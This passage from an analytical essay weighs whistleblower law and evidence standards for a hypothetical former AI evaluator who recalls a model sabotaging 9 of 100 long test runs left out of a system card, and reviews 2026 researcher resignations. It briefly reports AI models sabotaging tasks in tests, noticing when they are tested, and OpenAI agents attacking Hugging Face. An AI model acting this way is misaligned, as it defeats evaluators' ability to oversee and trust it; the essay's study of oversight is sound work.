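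The person must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that it concerned a breach. A breach need not be plainly illegal, because the Directive also counts acts or omissions that defeat "the object or the purpose" of EU rules. This can cover a warning about a company that technically complies while making a test useless. But the Directive does not protect a warning about a danger that no EU rule addresses, however serious the danger is.

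Suppose the invented evaluator had worked in the developer's Paris office. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Stopping a sabotage test before the model has finished might fall short of this, but it is hard to be sure because such tests have no standard length. The Act mostly requires developers to document their test results for the authorities. If the company had shown both results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, it might have broken no EU rule by leaving the less flattering long runs out of the public system card. The evaluator may not know what the AI Office received, but she could still have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

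Article 15 protects her if she then goes public, provided that one of these is true:

- She reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting to the company, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence.

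A company normally has three months after acknowledging a report to tell the person who made it what it has done, and an authority has three months, or six in justified cases. If the evaluator reports to the company and then to an authority, she may have to wait six to nine months before the first condition protects her. By then the developer may have replaced the model. The Directive allows her to start with the authority, which would shorten the wait by three months.

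The other conditions don't require her to wait, but they would be harder for her to meet. A 9% failure rate in a test is not obviously an imminent danger. An authority might lack the skill to assess a sabotage test, and that might count as a low prospect of success, but the examples in Article 15 concern destroyed evidence and collusion.

If she qualifies, she is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, as long as she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She cannot sign these rights away, but they depend on the national laws that carry out the Directive. An evaluator who had worked in San Francisco could send the same information through the AI Office's whistleblowing channel, but an arbitrator in California might disregard European protections.

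European human rights law can give more protection than the Directive. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accountants PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist tax documents that showed how multinational companies lawfully reduced their taxes. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that the fine violated his freedom of expression, because the public had a strong interest in the information. However, the case concerned a criminal fine rather than a private lawsuit, and the European court weighed the public benefit against the harm to PwC. The ruling gives a European evaluator a reasonable argument even if the company broke no rule, but she could not rely on it with much confidence.

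### Britain's tests for going public

British law comes closest to protecting what the evaluator wants to say. Under section 43B, a disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure. One is that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if nobody has broken a law. The word "likely" could still make it harder for the warning to qualify, because an appeal tribunal in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) took it to mean more than a possibility. The evaluator would do better to argue that the model is already endangering people who rely on its engineering work than to predict that it will injure someone.

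An evaluator in the London office of a Californian developer could also report a failure to comply with a legal obligation. Section 43B applies whether the law is British or foreign, so she could point to SB 53's ban on misleading statements, though SB 53 itself might not protect her.

A former employee can easily qualify for protection when she reports to her employer. To be protected when she reports to a "prescribed person", one of the regulators and other bodies the government has designated for particular subjects, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator to fill this role, and the existing bodies mostly deal with older subjects, such as workplace safety and personal data.

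Section 43G covers wider disclosures, including those to the press. The evaluator must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. She must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- She reasonably expects her employer to harm her if she reports to it or to a prescribed person.
- There is no prescribed person for the subject, and she reasonably expects that somebody will conceal or destroy evidence if she tells the employer.
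- She has already given substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.

Finally, going public must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers whom she told, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing and what the employer did after an earlier report. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. Her own confidentiality agreement is not one of these factors, and section 43J voids it to the extent that it blocks a protected disclosure.

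If the company ignored her report of the 9 failures and left the system card unchanged, she would meet the third condition and have a good case that telling a careful journalist was reasonable. She could lose the protection if a newspaper paid her for the interview, or if she made a claim she had no grounds to believe, such as that the company had faked the 1,000 short runs.

Section 43H covers disclosures about failures of an "exceptionally serious nature". A former employee must still reasonably believe that what she discloses is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in making the disclosure, but she need not have told anyone else first. A test showing that a model on sale would help people make a biological weapon might be serious enough, but a 9% rate of sabotage in a test, with no known victim, probably would not be.

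An evaluator's rights would therefore depend on where she worked, even if her knowledge and contract were the same. In San Francisco, the law might protect a report to the attorney general but would not protect an interview. In Paris, it might protect the interview after she had waited some months, and in London, as soon as the company had shown that it would not act. The danger does not explain these differences, because the same model is sold in all three cities.

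### How much a reasonable belief should excuse

All four laws protect a person who turns out to be wrong, as long as the belief was reasonable. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as what "a reasonable individual with a similar level of expertise in equivalent circumstances" would believe, so sincerity alone is not enough.

The main argument for this standard is that an insider, and especially a former one, cannot check everything. The evaluator cannot find out whether the long runs used the released version of the model, because the company holds the record and she cannot see it. If the law protected only accurate reports, she would risk her savings by reporting her concern. Suppose that 100 former evaluators each reasonably believe that a system card is misleading, and 70 of them are right. Under a law that protected only accurate reports, each would face a 30% chance of having no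 protection, and many of the 70 would keep quiet. If the law protects all 100, officials will investigate 30 mistaken reports. At two weeks each, those investigations would take 60 weeks of staff time, which seems modest compared with the benefit of finding 70 misleading cards.

The harm is greater if the 100 go to newspapers, because thirty companies would then face a false accusation that they could answer only by opening private records. British law handles this sensibly. It requires a firmer belief when a worker goes outside the company, and it requires a public disclosure to be reasonable as a whole. American lawmakers could copy this approach instead of excluding public warnings from protection altogether.

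A harder problem is that a "reasonable" standard rules out few claims when experts have no agreed measure. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270. A former employee who reasonably preferred the high figure could report the low one as dangerously misleading, and a colleague who preferred the low figure could just as reasonably disagree. The standard works better for the fact that the company left out 100 long runs than for an opinion about what those runs mean. An evaluator who wants protection should therefore report the omission and say that they don't know which version of the model the team tested.

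The worry about strategic reports mainly concerns people who are still employed. Ganz and Koch recommend that the law ignore a whistleblower's motive and presume retaliation if the company acts against her within 90 days of a report. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could then report a danger first, and to dismiss her within those 90 days, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway.

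Without such a rule, however, an honest employee may find retaliation almost impossible to prove. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true, so the result depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. It is usually better to place that burden on the company, because it has the records of its own decision.

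A former employee has no job to save, but she may work for a rival or be in a dispute over her equity. The 9 failures are just as real either way, so denying her protection because of a bad motive would be a mistake. The law can deal with abuse more narrowly. The Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and British tribunals can reduce a whistleblower's compensation by up to a quarter if she acted in bad faith.

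### No duty to speak

None of the four laws requires a former employee to speak, so she could keep quiet about the 9 failures indefinitely without breaking them. They restrict what a company may do to her if she does speak. SB 53 and the AI Act also require reports of certain serious incidents, but only from developers. The closest thing to a legal duty for her is the negligence argument in the California attorney general's 1985 opinion, which would be hard to apply to an abstract danger found in a test.

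A former evaluator's position changes if somebody summons her as a witness. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and Lau and colleagues report that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. If she received such a demand, she would normally have to answer truthfully, and her confidentiality agreement would not excuse her. But the investigators would first have to know that she had relevant information.

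## How much evidence a warning needs when outsiders cannot check it

A former evaluator whom nobody has summoned must judge for herself whether she knows enough to speak. De George's evidence condition excuses her from a duty to warn, because she remembers the 9 failures but kept no documents. That seems wrong when she is one of perhaps five people who know about them. Ethicists could lower the standard to reasonable belief, ask her only to prompt an investigation, or keep the condition and accept that she has no duty. To choose, they need some idea of how much people learn from a warning they cannot check, which is often surprisingly little.

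### How secrecy removes the duty

TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, part of a course for engineers, words the condition so that it also counts evidence the whistleblower can get but does not yet hold. An evaluator usually loses access to the logs on her last day at work, so her duty could end when she leaves, although she still knows as much as before. According to a commentary on the legal website LLRX, the practical reason for a strict standard is that managers will almost certainly deny wrongdoing. The commentary adds that few whistleblowers can get such strong evidence.

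Documents might not be enough either. If the evaluator had copied a spreadsheet showing 9 failures in 100 long runs, an impartial observer would learn that the runs took place, but not whether the tasks were harder than usual or whether the company later fixed the model. The company could offer either explanation and withhold the records needed to check it. Even the complete logs might leave a reasonable observer undecided, because experts haven't agreed on how long a sabotage test should be.

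Under this condition, insiders therefore have the weakest duty to warn when the public most needs their warning. If a car has a dangerous fuel tank, engineers outside the company can buy one and crash it, so an insider's claim is easy to support but also less necessary. If only five people know about the long runs, nobody else can give the warning, yet under the condition none of the five has a duty to do so. A developer could even weaken its former employees' duty by guarding its documents more closely. It is hard to defend a moral rule that gives this power to the company whose claim is in doubt.

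Still, the condition protects companies and colleagues from accusations they can't easily answer, and it spares whistleblowers from having to ruin themselves for a warning that nobody believes. Any replacement should address both problems.

### If reasonable belief were enough

Whistleblower laws protect people who report something they reasonably believe, and the evaluator would meet that standard. But these laws protect mistaken reports without requiring anyone to make them. A moral duty based on reasonable belief would require every evaluator with such a belief to speak, including those who were wrong. It could also require someone to risk her savings on a suspicion she thought only 60% likely to be true.

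Newspaper readers cannot inspect the grounds for a warning, so how much it should change their minds depends on how often people give such warnings when a safety claim is misleading and how often they do so when it is sound. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how to combine these rates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of published safety claims are misleading. An insider who knows about the test behind a claim warns the public 30% of the time if the claim is misleading, and 3% of the time, by mistake or out of malice, if it is sound. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are then misleading and 900 are sound. If a reader picks one insider for each claim before anyone has spoken, these insiders will give 30 correct warnings and 27 false ones. When one of them warns, the chance that the claim is misleading is therefore 30 in 57, or about 53%.

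Suppose instead that each claim has 50 insiders who decide independently, and the reader learns only that at least one of them warned. Nearly all of the 100 misleading claims will draw a warning, but so will about 704 of the sound ones, because the chance that none of the 50 insiders raises a false alarm is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. So only about 12% of the claims with a warning (100 of 804) are misleading.

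| What the reader learns | Chance that the claim is misleading |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| An insider picked in advance warned | 53% |
| At least one of 5 insiders warned | 40% |
| At least one of 50 insiders warned | 12% |

Each of the 50 insiders is as reliable as the one the reader picked in advance. The figures differ because a large group will usually contain someone who is mistaken or has a grudge, so the reader should expect to hear a warning whether or not anything is wrong. If a newspaper would have printed a warning from any of the 50, its readers get the weaker kind of evidence, and learning the name of the person who gave the warning does not help much.

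Only about five people know about the long runs, which helps the invented evaluator. At the same rates, a warning from at least one of them raises the chance to 40%. That is enough to take seriously, but well short of what would convince an impartial observer. The figure also depends on the reader knowing how few people could have spoken, which a journalist could usefully report.

If the reader learned that exactly one of the 50 insiders had warned, the same calculation would put the chance that the claim is misleading at about 1 in 8 million, since about 15 would be expected to warn about a misleading claim. That figure is not credible, because the calculation assumes that insiders decide independently.

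### Fear and shared sources

Fear undermines the assumption that insiders decide independently, because it affects all of them at once. If a company dismisses one researcher for speaking, all their colleagues hear about it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has frightened all its insiders into silence, whatever they know. If none of the 50 warns, the chance that the claim is misleading falls only from 10% to about 8%. A reader who wrongly assumed that the insiders were deciding independently and without fear would put the chance at about 1 in 100 million.

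There is good reason to expect this kind of silence. In focus groups held for *The Sound of Silence* (2019), a report by Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, public servants named futility and fear of retaliation as the main reasons for not speaking up. These explanations are self-reported and come from civil servants rather than AI researchers, but the office found that research elsewhere had reached the same conclusion. A sense of futility matters particularly when outsiders cannot check a claim, because an evaluator may reasonably doubt that anyone will believe her.

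Fear also affects how strong a warning is as evidence. It may put off careless accusers more than careful ones. If the danger of a lawsuit cuts correct warnings from 30% to 10% and mistaken ones from 3% to 0.3%, a warning from an insider picked in advance raises the chance of a real problem to 79%. This is why Kokotajlo's willingness to risk his equity made him easier to believe. But fear may silence cautious people and leave those with a grudge. If it cuts correct warnings to 3% and leaves mistaken ones at 3%, a warning is not evidence either way. An outsider seldom knows which effect is stronger. A sacrifice is also better evidence that a person is sincere than that she is right, since a sincere evaluator can still misread a spreadsheet.

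Several warnings look stronger than they are when they come from the same source. If two insiders picked in advance warn independently, the chance that the claim is misleading rises to about 92%, but it stays at 53% if one of them only heard about the long runs from the other. All five people who know about the runs may have learned of them from the same spreadsheet, and if it listed the wrong version of the model, all five are wrong. A journalist who finds a second source should therefore ask how that person learned about the runs.

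Counting accusations can also mislead when potential accusers decide whether to report based on what they expect the others to do. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model an offender who faces a punishment that is large compared with what he gains from the crime. Each additional victim adds to his risk, so abusing one person makes him less inclined to abuse another. A victim wants support before she accuses him, but she has reason to think that the others were spared and will not support her. In the model, reports can then become almost uninformative, which leaves crime common. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, find the same problem when a court adds up accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence and punishes him severely if so.

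Part of the argument about abusers choosing victims also applies to a developer that misdescribes one test, though the two are not much alike and there is no evidence that AI companies plan their omissions this way. If only the sabotage test was misleading, the staff who ran the other tests have nothing to report, so their silence is poor evidence against the evaluator. A warning about a particular test is also easier to weigh than several about a company's general attitude to safety.

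### What silence means when somebody can retaliate

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models the effect of retaliation as a game with three players. A principal, such as a regulator, wants to intervene when an agent, such as a manager, misbehaves. A monitor, such as one of the manager's staff, sees what the manager does and can send the regulator a message that nobody can verify. The manager can threaten to punish the staff member if the regulator intervenes.

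Suppose the regulator investigates whenever it gets a report and never otherwise. This policy exposes the reporter, because the arrival of investigators proves to the manager that somebody reported him. He can tell his one well-informed subordinate that he will end her career if they ever come. If she believes him and keeps quiet, he never has to carry out the threat, so he loses nothing by making it. In this model, the regulator then receives no reports, just as it would under an honest manager, and may conclude that nothing is wrong. A fall in the number of reports after a reform could likewise mean either less misconduct or more effective intimidation.

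The solution is for the regulator to react less strongly to reports, so that an investigation is weaker evidence that the employee reported. In an invented example, a manager threatens an employee with a punishment that would cost her $100,000 if her team is investigated. If the regulator investigates only after reports, reporting costs her $100,000. If it investigates 60% of the teams that report and a random 30% of the rest, reporting raises her chance of punishment from 30% to 60%, so the expected cost is $30,000. The manager would also have to punish people who had obeyed him to keep his threat believable, because if 1 in 10 employees reports, only 18% of investigations would involve a team that reported. The drawback is that the regulator ignores 40% of the reports it receives, which would be hard to defend if one of them concerned a dangerous model.

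*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) later tested the idea in a survey of workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The survey asked about harassment and automatically recorded a random share of the answers as complaints. Heath (2024), one of the researchers, calls this "hard garbling" in slides about the study. A worker whose answer is recorded as a complaint can plausibly deny making one, and the researchers lose little information because they know what share they altered. Suppose 60 of 1,000 workers complain and the survey turns 20% of the other 940 answers into complaints. It will record 248 complaints. The researchers can work back from that total to 60, but if a manager sees a complaint recorded for one worker, there is only a 24% chance that she made it.

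According to a later abstract by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, the method increased the rate of reported physical harassment by 290% from 1.5%, sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%, and threatening behaviour by 45% from 9.9%. Removing the labels that showed which team a worker belonged to did not significantly increase reporting. This suggests that ordinary anonymity may not reassure people much, at least if they suspect that somebody can still identify them. The survey concerned harassment in factories, so the percentages probably don't apply to evaluators, but it is good evidence that fear kept workers from reporting much of what they knew.

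A public warning cannot use garbling directly. A newspaper can't print accusations at random to protect the real ones, and once it publishes the 9 failures, the company knows that one of five people talked. An outside evaluator could protect sources better by examining the full records of several tests each quarter, with the tests chosen partly at random. If it then asked for all the sabotage runs, the company could not tell whether somebody had tipped off the evaluator. A developer with no such checks leaves its insiders exposed, because any outsider who asks an unusually precise question has probably heard something from one of them.

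The model also gives the public reason not to treat employees' silence as evidence of safety. A company may truthfully say that none of its employees has complained, but the public would need to know what happens to those who do.

### A duty to prompt an investigation

The second repair is to require a former employee only to tell somebody with access which records to request, rather than to prove her claim. Her evidence could be good enough for this even if it convinced no one. The case of Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, shows why this can work and what it depends on.

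Theranos claimed to run many tests accurately on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, both recent graduates, joined in 2013 and left in 2014. They saw the company's own devices give inconsistent results for the same blood, fail quality-control checks, and produce readings that colleagues discarded as outliers. Shultz also knew about a trial of the syphilis test. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the devices detected about 65% of known infections in one round and 80% in another, but that the company claimed 95% in its report. As in the invented evaluator's case, an insider remembered a worse result than the company reported. The company denied that anything was wrong, and Shultz's grandfather, a director and former US secretary of state, at first took its side.

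Two outside checks on Theranos existed independently of Shultz and Cheung. One was proficiency testing, in which an approved programme regularly sends a laboratory samples whose correct values the laboratory does not know, and scores the results. American rules require the laboratory to analyse these samples the same way it analyses patients' samples. Shultz believed that Theranos was analysing them on other manufacturers' machines while using its own devices for patients. In 2014 he described the practice, under a false name, to New York's health department, which ran one of these programmes. An official replied that it sounded like a form of cheating. Neither Shultz nor the official had to determine how accurate the devices were, because the rule reduced the dispute to which machines had analysed the samples.

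The other check was federal inspection. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates clinical laboratories, and inspectors visited the laboratory that month. They could demand records that neither she nor a journalist could obtain. Fortune (2016) reported that they found the laboratory's practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety". A Fortune article from March 2016 cited an inspection report showing that Theranos had kept running a test despite erratic quality-control results, and that 81 patients had received results without adequate controls over six months. CMS then proposed to revoke the laboratory's licence and ban the company's two top executives from the business for at least two years (Los Angeles Times, *Federal health regulators seek to revoke license of Theranos blood-testing lab*, 2016).

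The inspection did not confirm everything that former employees had alleged. In a statement on the audit, Theranos emphasised that CMS had made no finding on proficiency-testing "cheating", or on an allegation that managers had told staff to keep testing patients despite signs of trouble. Theranos had an interest in saying so, and the lack of a finding does not show that an allegation was false. But the gap between the allegations and the findings shows why a duty to prompt an investigation is easier to accept than a duty to prove the allegations. Cheung's complaint was useful because it led inspectors to the right laboratory, and the serious faults they documented there did not have to match her account at every point.

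Routine inspections can also give a complainant some of the cover that Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend, since laboratories expect them anyway. The complainant had little cover in this case because CMS, in a letter to Theranos, called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", from which the company could tell that somebody had complained.

Without proficiency testing and inspection, Shultz and Cheung would have had much less to offer. They could still have talked to the *Wall Street Journal*, which published its first investigation in October 2015, but readers would have had to choose between believing former junior staff and believing a company then valued at about $9 billion. Outsiders would probably have found the truth eventually. G2 Intelligence's *Government Scrutiny of Theranos Increases* describes a study in which researchers at a New York medical school sent 60 patients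 to Theranos sites in Arizona and compared their results with those from the two large laboratory companies, LabCorp and Quest. The study raised doubts about the company's testing without help from any insider, but it appeared in 2016, and more patients would have relied on bad results if regulators had waited for it.

A former AI evaluator cannot send the model to an equivalent of an outside laboratory like LabCorp, and no inspector has a general power to enter the company and demand its logs. A developer could also copy a trick from proficiency testing and submit a specially prepared version of its model to an outside test. A duty to prompt an investigation therefore makes sense in blood testing, but in AI it works only where similar checks exist.

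Where they do exist, she needs only to know of a record or a repeatable test that would show whether she is right, and to have some reason beyond rumour to believe it would support her. The existence of 100 long runs qualifies. A general feeling that the safety team had become careless is not enough, because an investigator would not know where to begin and nothing could prove her wrong.

This standard does not excuse her if she warns someone she knows will ignore her and then considers the matter closed. It also does not help if no investigator has access, because she would again be asking people to believe a warning they cannot check.

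### Keeping the condition

Defenders of De George could use the Bayesian example to argue that his condition was right. On this view, if a public warning that nobody can check raises readers' estimate of the chance that a claim is misleading from 10% to only 12%, it does them little good, so nobody has a duty to ruin herself to give it.

This is a good reason to keep De George's condition for a public warning with serious consequences, although its strength depends on how many insiders could have given the warning. A warning from at least one of five insiders is much stronger evidence than a warning from at least one of 50, and neither calculation includes the investigation that a newspaper story might start. It is a poor reason to excuse her from reporting confidentially to someone who can open the records, since that person doesn't need to be convinced beforehand. De George's condition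 treats every audience like newspaper readers, who can't check the records themselves.

People who keep the condition should also ask employees to put their objections in writing before they leave. An evaluator who disagrees with a system card can send an internal memo to the managers who approved it, giving the number and length of the runs. She need not take a copy home. If an investigator comes later, the memo will show what she reported and when, and the company will find it harder to claim that nobody knew. A written objection is much less risky for her than a public warning, although it may still damage her career. An evaluator who left without writing a memo can still write down what she remembers now, while she knows which parts she saw for herself.

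### The harm of false alarms

If more people speak on weaker evidence, more of them will be wrong. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that protecting whistleblowers on the basis of their beliefs produced more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Requiring facts reduced these problems. A revised abstract (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) is more cautious but still reports that unfounded claims made prosecutors less inclined to investigate.

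The number of fraudulent claims is probably a worse guide to former employees than to current staff, who may report wrongdoing to protect their jobs. The effect on investigators matters more, because they will grow tired of mistaken tips whoever sends them. Each false alarm therefore makes later whistleblowers less credible. In the invented example, if insiders warned about 10% of sound claims instead of 3%, a warning from an insider picked in advance would raise the chance that a claim was misleading to 25%, not 53%.

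A false alarm can also hurt the public it was meant to protect. In 2014, opponents of vaccination publicised a "whistleblower" at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and claimed that the agency had hidden a 3.4-fold increase in autism risk among African American boys. According to Science-Based Medicine's *The CDC whistleblower saga*, a highly critical account, the figure came from an incompetent reanalysis of a ten-year-old study. That study had found no evidence that children with autism were more likely to have received their first measles, mumps and rubella vaccine early. William Thompson, the insider, was a CDC scientist who had helped write the study. He said that he and his co-authors had left out a statistically significant result, but that he would never advise parents against vaccination.

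Like the invented evaluator, Thompson complained about an omission, and other people turned his complaint into a claim that vaccines were dangerous. Scientists could examine the reanalysis, which the journal later retracted, and could refer to many other studies of vaccines and autism. Even so, campaigners made a film in 2016 about the supposed cover-up. A mistaken story about the 9 failures would be harder to correct, because the correction would have to come from the company, using records that readers could not see. One case cannot show how often warnings are wrong, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure for AI.

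If the evaluator is wrong about the released model, customers may switch to a rival that never ran long sabotage tests, and readers may treat her former colleagues as liars. Other developers may also decide it is safer not to run tests that could produce an embarrassing number.

How much evidence a former employee needs depends on what she wants her listener to do. Let *H* be the harm of leaving a misleading claim uncorrected and *C* the harm of acting against a sound one. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is misleading exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*). If an unnecessary investigation does a twentieth of the harm of leaving a misleading claim uncorrected, the threshold for investigating is 1/21, or about 5%. If withdrawing a sound model does as much harm as leaving a misleading claim uncorrected, the threshold for withdrawal is 50%. A 40% chance that the claim is misleading therefore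 easily justifies inspecting the logs, but not withdrawing the model.

On these numbers, even the 10% probability before any warning would justify an investigation. No regulator or outside evaluator has enough staff to examine every claim, so a warning mainly helps them decide which to examine first. This supports giving an investigator weak but specific evidence, and requiring considerably more evidence before telling customers to stop using the product.

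A former employee who gives a warning should also say what would change her mind. If she later learns that the long runs used an older version and that the released model passed the same test, she should correct herself as publicly as she spoke. The company will have good reason to publicise the correction, but readers who distrusted its original claim may believe the correction only if it comes from her.

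## How much detail a former employee should disclose, and to whom

A former evaluator who decides to give a warning must also decide how much detail to include. If she says only that she is worried, nobody can check her claim. Giving the failure rate, run length and model version would let someone with access check it quickly, but would also reveal most of what her confidentiality agreement protects. Some details could also help an attacker, whether or not a contract covers them. She should therefore consider whether disclosing each detail would break a promise and whether it could hurt anyone.

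### Five levels of disclosure

| Level | How the evaluator might put it | What a listener can check | What promise it may break | What harm it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General alarm | "Companies are selling models they do not know how to control." | Nothing about this model | Non-disparagement, if it points to her employer | May frighten people without giving them anything to do |
| A named claim is unreliable | "Do not rely on the 0.2% sabotage rate in the system card." | Only that the card contains the figure | Non-disparagement, and perhaps confidentiality | Customers may abandon a sound model |
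| A question outsiders should ask | "How long did the 1,000 runs last, and did the team do any longer ones?" | Whether the card answers it, and how the company responds | Confidentiality, if the question gives away the answer | Very little |
| An account of the flawed method | "The team stopped the 1,000 runs early. At full length, the model failed 9 of 100." | Nearly everything, but only with the logs or the test | Confidentiality | Unfair damage to the company if she is wrong about the model version |
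| Documents | The logs of the 100 long runs, which she did not keep | That the runs took place, and on which version and tasks if the logs are complete | Confidentiality, and perhaps trade-secret law | May expose test tasks, training methods and colleagues' names |

More detail does not always make a warning more useful. Calling a named claim unreliable may be the worst of the five choices, because it accuses the company without giving anyone a specific point to answer. It may also expose the former employee to a defamation suit, because American courts can treat an opinion as a factual claim if it implies that she knows damaging facts she has not stated.

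Asking the developer a question reveals less than disclosing the details and can achieve more. The developer then has to disclose the long runs, refuse to answer, or lie. A refusal is only weak evidence, since companies often decline to answer reasonable questions. If 10% of safety claims are misleading, and developers refuse to answer 90% of the time when a claim is misleading and 40% when it is sound, a refusal raises the chance that the claim is misleading to 20%. A lie would be riskier for the company than the original omission, because the company could not defend "we did not do any longer runs" as literally true.

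A former employee's account of the method is most useful to someone who can repeat the test, and the confidential failure rate helps that person plan how many runs to do. An outside evaluator who knows that the model failed about 9% of the long runs can plan on 30 new ones, which would give a 94% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the true rate were 1%, the same chance would require about 280 runs. Long runs are expensive, so knowing the rate could decide whether anyone can afford the check. The former employee can leave out the tasks themselves and her colleagues' names without making the account less useful.

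Disclosing documents can prompt a company to release more of the record. In 2021, Frances Haugen gave the press internal Facebook research that she had copied before leaving the company. Facebook objected that journalists had misread its findings about teenagers, and published some of the slides with its own notes. It is unlikely to have done so if she had only described the research from memory. Publishing test records, however, could spoil the test for later models by revealing the sabotage tasks.

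She can always add detail later, but she cannot take it back, which is a good reason to start with less.

### What the departing researchers of 2026 said

The researchers who resigned over safety in September 2026 all gave a general alarm. The best known is Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a thread quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He had first raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*

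Press accounts of the thread mention no particular evaluation. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon was slightly more specific, saying that models know when they are being tested. This is a reason to doubt safety tests in general, but he did not apply it to a published result. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he feared the pressure to race would force it to. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which suggests he was sincere but gives outsiders no result to check.

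Coxon might have discussed Anthropic's published assessment of the risk that its models would go off the rails. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) mentions that the company had raised this assessment from "very low" to "low" in August. A warning about it would have been far easier to investigate than a warning about a race. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and did not work on safety, so he may have known no more about the assessment than the public did.

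Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Senators from both parties responded within about two days. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," said one House Democrat quoted in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

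Coxon's post, a warning with no detail in it, may have helped outsiders get the access that a detailed warning needs, or it may have appeared when companies and politicians were about to act anyway. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked in July for ways to slow development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the same month. Lichtenberg adds that public opinion had turned against data centres early in the year.

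The lack of detail did limit what anyone could do with the warning. According to The Daily Wire, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wanted Anthropic to delay going public until the "whistleblower" claims had been fully investigated. It is hard to see where investigators would have begun, since Coxon had not named a test, a record or a date. Even a simple warning can be misreported. Within a week, The Indian Express had attributed Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon.

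Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels both used to work at Google DeepMind on the safety of artificial general intelligence (systems that match people at most tasks). Chughtai wrote on 14 September that AI could kill everyone. DNA India (2026) reports that he cited the attack on Hugging Face and asked companies to slow down, coordinate and be more open. Engels, who posted three weeks after leaving, wanted development to be slow enough to allow for "actually knowing how aligned current systems are". This wish implies some doubt about every developer's published assessments, but press accounts of the two statements mention no particular evaluation at Google or elsewhere.

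Engels then joined METR, where he plans to study whether current safeguards are sufficient. A former employee who does this may help check safety claims without revealing secrets, because knowing how one company tests its models helps in deciding what to ask another. He can help less with DeepMind's own claims, because he presumably cannot bring its unpublished results with him, and the companies that have announced embedded access for METR are Anthropic and OpenAI.

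After Coxon's resignation, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews on frominside.ai with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had put 12 of its 22 recorded interviews online when Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the project. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts it at 10% or more and calls that figure absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that its sample overrepresents safety staff.

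Press accounts of the interviews contain no failure rates or named tests, and Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* complains that they offer no agreed solution. The public doesn't need an insider to learn that many researchers think extinction is possible. In a survey by AI Impacts, which Smartmania also reports, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 10%, although only about a tenth of the people contacted replied. Mary Phuong of DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. This is honest, but it gives them little they can check. If she had given them a question to ask about a particular test, they could have used it without trusting her.

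Contracts may partly explain this reticence. But these researchers were mostly arguing that the whole industry is moving too fast, and one failure rate would hardly have affected that argument. Even David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's system card according to thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, built his case on incidents that were already public. Readers should not infer from any of these statements that the published test results are sound.

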